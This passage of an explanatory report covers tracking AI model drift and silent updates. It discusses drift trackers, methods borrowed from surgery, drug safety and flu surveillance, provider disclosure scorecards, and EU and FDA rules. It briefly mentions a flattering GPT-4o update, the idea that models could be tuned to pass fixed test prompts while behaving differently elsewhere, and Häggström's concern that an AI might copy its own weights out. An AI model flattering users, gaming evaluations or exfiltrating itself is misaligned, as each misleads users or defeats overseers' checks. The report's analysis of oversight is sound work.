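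An earlier alarm on the site was much worse. Until September 13, 2026, its hourly check recorded an incident whenever a 24-hour average fell by 10%. The check used no significance test, and the answers were cut off at 500 tokens. The site has since retracted all 446 incidents.

AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* reported that none of the site's 75 detectors had fired as of November 8, 2026. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because the detectors look only for declines and a steadily improving model would never set one off. They also restart whenever the site changes its tests, so a series of small declines could go unnoticed.

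The faults a tracker can detect also depend on what it tests. AI Stupid Level uses the companies' APIs, which the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 did not affect. MarginLab runs Claude Code itself and could have detected them. Starlog describes another tracker, ModelRegression, that runs 30 daily tests through companies' own command-line programs, so it detects bugs in those programs as well as changes in the models. But its grader is a language model, which could also change.

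### Adjusting for harder work

A surgeon who operates on the sickest patients will lose more of them than an equally good colleague. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000), Stefan Steiner and colleagues adapted the CUSUM to allow for this. Before each heart operation, a score based on things like age and other illnesses gives the patient's probability of dying, p. To detect a doubling of the odds of death, the chart adds one of these amounts after the operation:

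If the patient dies: ln(2 / (1 + p))

If the patient survives: −ln(1 + p)

A death adds 0.67 to the sum if the patient's risk was 2%, but 0.43 if it was 30%. Survival subtracts 0.02 for the low-risk patient and 0.26 for the high-risk one. As in an ordinary CUSUM, the sum never goes below zero, and passing a threshold triggers an alarm.

Tests with fixed questions don't need this correction, but measurements from real use do. In this invented example, the people using an AI service start giving it harder work:

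| Month | Easy tasks | Success on easy tasks | Hard tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 800 | 90% | 200 | 40% | 80% |
| June | 500 | 92% | 500 | 44% | 68% |

The model got better at both kinds of task, yet its overall success rate fell by 12 points. At January's rates, June's mix of tasks would have given 65%, so the model gained three points after adjusting for the mix. If people keep bringing harder problems to better models, the share of satisfied users could stay flat for years while capability rises, and anyone who saw only the satisfaction figures would think capability had plateaued.

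The surgical method assumes that someone can measure the risk before the operation, without knowing the outcome. AI services have no agreed score for the difficulty of a request, and outsiders usually can't see the requests. The experts Rao and colleagues consulted wanted to know whether a system's users were, for example, children or doctors, because that changes the stakes. They also asked how to record how people change their behaviour as they use AI. Someone who has learned to write better prompts may get better answers from an unchanged model, and a score based on the type of task would not correct for that.

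Risk scores also go out of date. As heart surgery improved, older scores predicted too many deaths and made most surgeons look better than average. A difficulty score for AI tasks would probably go out of date faster. An analyst could instead keep a sample of real requests and run both an old snapshot of the model and the new one on them.

### Side-effect reports and user complaints

After a drug goes on sale, doctors and patients report suspected side effects to national databases. These reports don't show how common a side effect is, because nobody reports the uneventful cases and many harmed people don't report anything either. Disproportionality analysis avoids part of this problem by comparing reports with other reports. Here is an invented example:

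| | Liver damage | Other side effects | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 98,500 | 99,000 |

Liver damage accounts for 3% of the reports about Drug A and about 0.5% of the reports about other drugs. Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 5.9. A widely used rule, which Stephen Evans and colleagues published in 2001, treats a combination of drug and reaction as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic is at least 4. The last condition makes chance an unlikely explanation. A signal is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that the drug caused the damage.

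Publicity can produce a signal or make one much larger. If a news story about Drug A prompted people to report 60 more past cases of liver damage, the ratio would rise from 5.9 to 16.8 even though no one else had become ill.

This happened in New Zealand in 2007 and 2008, after the maker of the thyroid drug Eltroxin changed the inactive ingredients of its tablets. The name and the active ingredient stayed the same. In *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (2009), Kate Faasse and colleagues report that the country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects from the drug in 30 years, then more than 1,400 in 18 months. In a later study, Faasse and colleagues found that reports of particular symptoms increased after television news mentioned them. Some patients may well have reacted to the new tablets, but the number of reports could not show how many.

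Complaints about AI services have the same weakness. The online complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had real causes, but their number also depended on how many people had heard that the product was getting worse. One expert told Rao and colleagues that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Another said people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

A company could apply the drug method by comparing the share of complaints about a new version that concern forgetfulness, for example, with the share for other versions. General anger would increase complaints of every kind, so the share would stay about the same. Publicity about forgetfulness would still distort it.

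The method assumes that reports identify the right product and that people report on different products in similar ways. Patients can read a drug's name on the packet, but ChatGPT users may not know which version answered them. A company also often moves everyone to the new version within days, so the comparison has to use complaints from an earlier period, when different news may have affected what people reported. Automatically attaching a version identifier to each complaint would solve the first problem. Keeping a small random group on the old version, without telling people which version they have, would help with the second.

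### How influenza laboratories follow a changing virus

The World Health Organization has coordinated a network of influenza laboratories since 1952. Many of their samples come from sentinel sites, selected clinics that test patients with the same defined symptoms every week. News coverage affects these collections much less than it affects voluntary reports. The laboratories compare the viruses with reference strains and use the results to recommend new vaccines twice a year.

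The comparison often uses blood serum from ferrets that have recovered from infection with a reference strain. A technician repeatedly dilutes the serum to half its strength to find the weakest serum that still stops a virus from clumping red blood cells. If the serum works against the reference strain at a dilution of 1 in 1,280 but against a new virus only at 1 in 160, the new virus needs serum eight times as strong. The distance between the two viruses is log₂(8), or 3 units.

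Derek Smith and colleagues turned a large table of such distances into a map in *Mapping the Antigenic and Genetic Evolution of Influenza Virus* (2004). They used 273 H3N2 viruses, collected between 1968 and 2003, and 79 serums. A computer placed them so that distances on the map matched the measured ones as closely as possible. The viruses formed 11 clusters. Their genes changed fairly steadily over the years, but their positions on the map tended to stay within one cluster for a few years and then jump to the next. Some small genetic changes had a large effect on whether existing immunity recognised the virus.

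Virologists call the gradual accumulation of mutations antigenic drift, which includes these jumps between clusters. Antigenic shift happens when a human influenza virus gets a completely different surface protein, usually from a bird or pig virus, as happened before the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Serums against the old strains hardly react with the new virus, so it is too far away to place on the old map.

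### A map of model versions

A similar map for AI would show whether a lineage keeps moving in one direction or returns to where it started, which comparisons of neighbouring versions can't show. For example, four successive versions might each be 4 units from the last, on a scale where two runs of the same model typically differ by 1 unit. If the first and fourth versions are 12 units apart, the lineage has moved steadily in one direction. If they are 1 unit apart, it has come back to where it started. If the lineage were levelling off, its steps would shrink to about 1 unit, the typical difference between runs of the same model.

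To make such a map, a laboratory would need:

- Old versions that it can still run, or at least their stored replies to the same questions under known settings.
- Several reference versions from different periods.
- A null test of each version.
- Evidence that distance on the map corresponds to something people care about, such as more errors or more flattery.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Influenza laboratories measure a property with an obvious meaning, whether existing immunity recognises a virus. AI models have many traits, and a model's wording can change a lot with little effect on its accuracy. Separate maps for programming, refusals and flattery would probably be more useful than one map for everything.

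Influenza surveillance also relies on laboratories obtaining and keeping samples, but outsiders can keep only a commercial model's answers, not the model itself. AI monitoring has no equivalent of the sentinel clinics either. A fixed group of volunteers who shared their conversations every month could fill part of that gap, if the organisers recruited similar users to replace those who left.

A developer can also replace the whole base model under the same product name, which resembles antigenic shift more than drift. The reference questions may then be too easy to distinguish the newest versions, in which case the laboratory would have to start a new map and test some models on both the old and new questions.

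### Clinical AI and rules for planned changes

Medicine has gone further than most fields in applying these methods to AI. Ghada Zamzmi and other researchers, many of them at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used control charts to monitor the images going into medical AI systems (*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, 2025). In one simulation, the charts detected within a day that chest X-rays of children had replaced those of adults. The FDA also offers a free CUSUM tool for AI devices, AIM-CU, which helps users choose settings based on an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates how long detection will take.

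In guidance published in September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI asked hospitals to keep checking the quality of AI tools after installing them. They also encouraged voluntary, confidential reporting of safety problems, much like the reporting of side effects. Later that month, the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift.

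Most of this work assumes that the model stays fixed while the hospital around it changes. If the images change but the model doesn't, a chart of the images can show staff that the model may become less reliable. With a chatbot, the users, the model and the surrounding software can all change in the same week. A chart of the inputs alone would not reveal a bad update, and if staff charted only the results, they could not tell whether the update or a change in users was responsible.

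The FDA also has rules for medical AI that its maker intends to update. Normally, a company needs new authorisation for a significant change to a device. Under a 2022 law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan and then make the changes in that plan without applying again. In its guidance on such plans for AI, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

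For example, a company whose software finds lung tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. In the protocol, the company would state where the data will come from, how it will keep test images out of training, and what accuracy the new version must reach. If a version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. Using the software to look for a different disease would normally be outside the plan and require a new application.

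Such plans could make it easier to follow a lineage, because the company has to define acceptable change before it sees the results. They depend on the device having a specific purpose and on experts being able to agree on what counts as good performance, and a general chatbot meets neither condition. OpenAI could write a plan for one trait, such as the largest acceptable increase in flattery between versions, but a plan covering everything people do with ChatGPT would be impossible to test. Cursor's five-hour updates would also need a largely automatic protocol, with tests sensitive enough to catch small losses before they add up.

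NIST has so far described the problems of monitoring AI services without settling on methods. For their 2026 report, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants asked how to choose a baseline, how to tell when a model had become stale, and how large a deviation should lead to a review. The report also lists the cost of tracking systems over long periods as a barrier. Control charts partly answer the question about deviations, because an organisation can set the threshold by how many false alarms it is willing to investigate each year. The organisation still has to decide how large a fall in performance would matter to the people who use the service.

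## The version records that tracking requires

Suppose someone tests the model behind a service's alias every month for a year, using 500 new questions of similar difficulty each time. After the third month, the provider points the alias at a new model, and the true score falls from 80% to 74%. If the tester knows when the switch happened, they can pool the results for each model and measure the six-point fall with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. If they don't know and compare the first six months with the last six, the first average mixes both models and comes to 77%, so the fall appears to be three points instead of six.

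A flat series of scores has the same problem. It suggests a plateau only if the provider kept updating the model, and the scores alone can't show whether it did.

Testers can record the date, the model identifier they requested, the one the service returned, the company hosting the model and the settings. Only the provider can supply the rest, such as the dates when an alias switched to a different model version or when a system prompt, filter or default effort level changed.

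### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall published their Silent Updates Scorecard in August 2026 to measure how much of this information is public. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21, and has a shorter section for seven companies that host other developers' models. The 29 main questions cover topics such as changelogs, notice before retirement and the link between safety tests and particular versions. Many answers earn 0 or 1, while numerical ones, such as days of notice, earn up to 3. One researcher scored all the providers using ordinary API access and public documents, including archived web pages from the previous year.

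The average was 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI had the most, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. The individual answers are more useful than the totals:

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents snapshots that users can pin (keep requesting by name) | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
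| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated for safety | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders link an API response to the evaluation of that model | 0 of 9 |
| Says which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers request snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't specify which of these OpenAI tested. Anthropic is the only provider that names the snapshot, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

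A second author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently, so it is unclear how often another rater would have disagreed. The paper also gives both three and four as the number of providers that document changes in the behaviour of existing models. A low score means that outsiders couldn't find the information, so a company with a low score may still have excellent internal records.

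Some of the missing information would be easy to provide. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model, but the other six hosts don't. Replicate identifies each version by a content hash, a short code calculated from the files that changes whenever the files do. Old versions stay available under their codes. Testers therefore can't confuse two versions that share a name, though they still have to trust Replicate to run the files that the code identifies.

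Contracts can also restrict testing. Cohere, which came second on the scorecard, forbids benchmarking in its terms of use. Five other providers have broader clauses about competing products that might also forbid it. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect benchmarking done in good faith for research or auditing.

### When a change should trigger disclosure

Rules about updates often apply only to "material" or "substantial" changes, without saying how large those are. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead, each with its own duty:

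| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, filter, router, tool or reasoning budget | Record the change publicly within a fixed period |

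The component trigger would have covered two of the three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026, the lower default effort and the limit on answer length. It would not have covered the third, the idle-session bug, until Anthropic knew the bug existed. The drift trigger would have detected that bug only if the fixed prompts included an idle session.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a harder case. Flattery is neither a refusal nor a dangerous capability in the usual sense, so the update might have set off only the drift trigger, which would have required OpenAI to update a document but not to repeat its safety evaluation. A provider could avoid this gap by adding flattery to the tests for the first trigger, but it would have to anticipate each such trait.

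The thresholds and the baseline version are also undecided. To catch a gradual decline, the provider would have to compare each update with the last fully evaluated version, not just the previous one. Providers might also train their models to do well on the fixed prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones.

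Providers would have to pay for all this and would lose some freedom to make quick changes. The cost depends mostly on what they are required to do. Software can record a date and an identifier for every checkpoint, even at Cursor's pace of one every five hours, but no company could repeat a full safety evaluation that often.

The best argument for not announcing a change is security. Suppose a provider learns of a prompt that gets its model to explain how to make a weapon, and blocks it with a new filter the same day. Waiting for an evaluation would leave the weakness open. A detailed notice could help attackers get around the filter or try the same prompt on other companies' models.

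Security concerns justify delaying the details of a fix, but someone tracking the service needs only an entry such as "input filter changed, November 3" to avoid attributing a change in refusals to new weights. Attackers would learn little from that entry, since anyone can already detect many changes with cheap tests. To stop providers from labelling ordinary changes as security fixes, a regulator could receive the full explanation immediately and the public later.

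### Testing an update before accepting it

Companies that build products on someone else's model (deployers) can also run their own checks. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that a deployer write down what its product needs, test each kind of risk separately, and hold back any update that fails. The deployer of a programming assistant might require that more than 95% of database code pass its tests, that all structured data be in the right format, and that no code break the security rules. Separate requirements stop a gain in one area from hiding a loss in another.

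The researchers tested the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times by hand. Database and login code stayed fairly stable from model to model, but structured data often broke. Sonnet 4 also wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers take this as a sign of a silent change, but chance could easily explain it, since a model that makes a particular mistake in 20% of its attempts will avoid it in three runs about half the time.

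The same problem affects the pass marks. With 100 test prompts, a model whose true pass rate is 96% would fail the "more than 95%" requirement about 37% of the time. A model that writes insecure code in 1% of cases would pass all 50 security tests 61% of the time. Chishti and colleagues leave open how to set the thresholds and how many runs are enough.

A deployer can hold back an update only if the old version remains available, which requires a pinned snapshot. If the provider changes the model behind an alias, customers are already using the new version when the tests fail. The deployer can then rewrite its prompts or switch to another model, but it can't refuse the update. The test results would still help with long-term tracking if deployers kept them with dates and identifiers, as the proposal recommends.

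### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model as starting with its large pretraining run and including everything the same provider later does to it, before or after release, so one model can cover many snapshots. Products with different names could therefore legally be the same model if they share a base, and a new base would be a new model even if it kept an old name. The provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life.

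As a rough guide, the European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified model if its training used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. By that measure, Cursor would be the provider of Composer 2, since its training used about three times as much computing as the Kimi base model. The one-third rule does not define when a provider's own updates are large enough to need a new evaluation.

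The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives more detail. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, those that could cause harm on a very large scale. For each of these models, signatories write a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, such as when further training, new tools or more reasoning materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before releasing the changed model.

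A company must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a better one is due within a month. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog. The company must give the updated report to the EU's AI Office within five business days, or up to 15 business days later if it acts in good faith and sends an interim report.

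The code doesn't define how large a change must be to count as "material". Many changes that matter to users also don't affect the risks it covers. A company could lower the default reasoning effort, or make its model more flattering, and reasonably conclude that its explanation still holds. Without a release test for sycophancy, OpenAI might not have known that there was anything to report about the GPT-4o update.

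Most of these records will not be public. Signatories publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove trade secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office could therefore hold dated changelogs that outside researchers cannot see. Deployers have somewhat better access, because signatories must normally answer their justified requests for further information within 14 days, according to Freshfields' *The final general-purpose AI Code of Practice*.

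The AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and impose fines only since August 2, 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance with these duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

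### Access to retired models

The code requires companies to keep technical documents, but not weights, for at least ten years after a model's release. Anthropic has voluntarily gone further, promising in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons is that researchers still have much to learn by comparing old models with new ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen nothing comparable from other AI companies.

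A developer can keep a model's weights without letting outsiders use them. Anthropic says it has to retire old models because the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, but paying users can still choose the model and researchers can request access through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not promised to do this for other models.

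The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *On model weight preservation* that keeping a model's weights could be reckless if the model turned out to be dangerous enough, because someone might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. A company that deleted such a model could still keep the model's answers to standard tests.

A retired model sometimes stays available on another host. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it from its own API, and that it kept a Cohere model for about eleven months longer than Cohere did. Testers can use the extra time, but they need to compare the two hosts while both still offer the model, since different filters or serving software could change the results.

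After the last host withdraws a snapshot, testers have only the replies they saved, which can answer some questions but not others:

| Question about the retired version | Are saved replies enough? |
|---|---|
| How would a new judge grade its answers? | Yes |
| Did its successor do better on the same questions? | Yes, if the settings match and the questions haven't leaked |
| How would it do on new questions? | No |
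| Would newly invented attacks work against it? | No |
| How would it behave at a different effort level? | No |
| Would retraining it lead to the same changes again? | No, this requires the weights |

Without the old version, a tester also has to measure long-term change by adding up comparisons between versions that were available at the same time. If each comparison has an independent margin of error of three points, a chain of ten has a margin of about 9.5 points, while a direct comparison of the first and last versions would have a margin of three. Keeping snapshots available for longer shortens the chain. Over ten years, keeping each snapshot for two years instead of one cuts the number of comparisons from about ten to five, which reduces the margin to 6.7 points.
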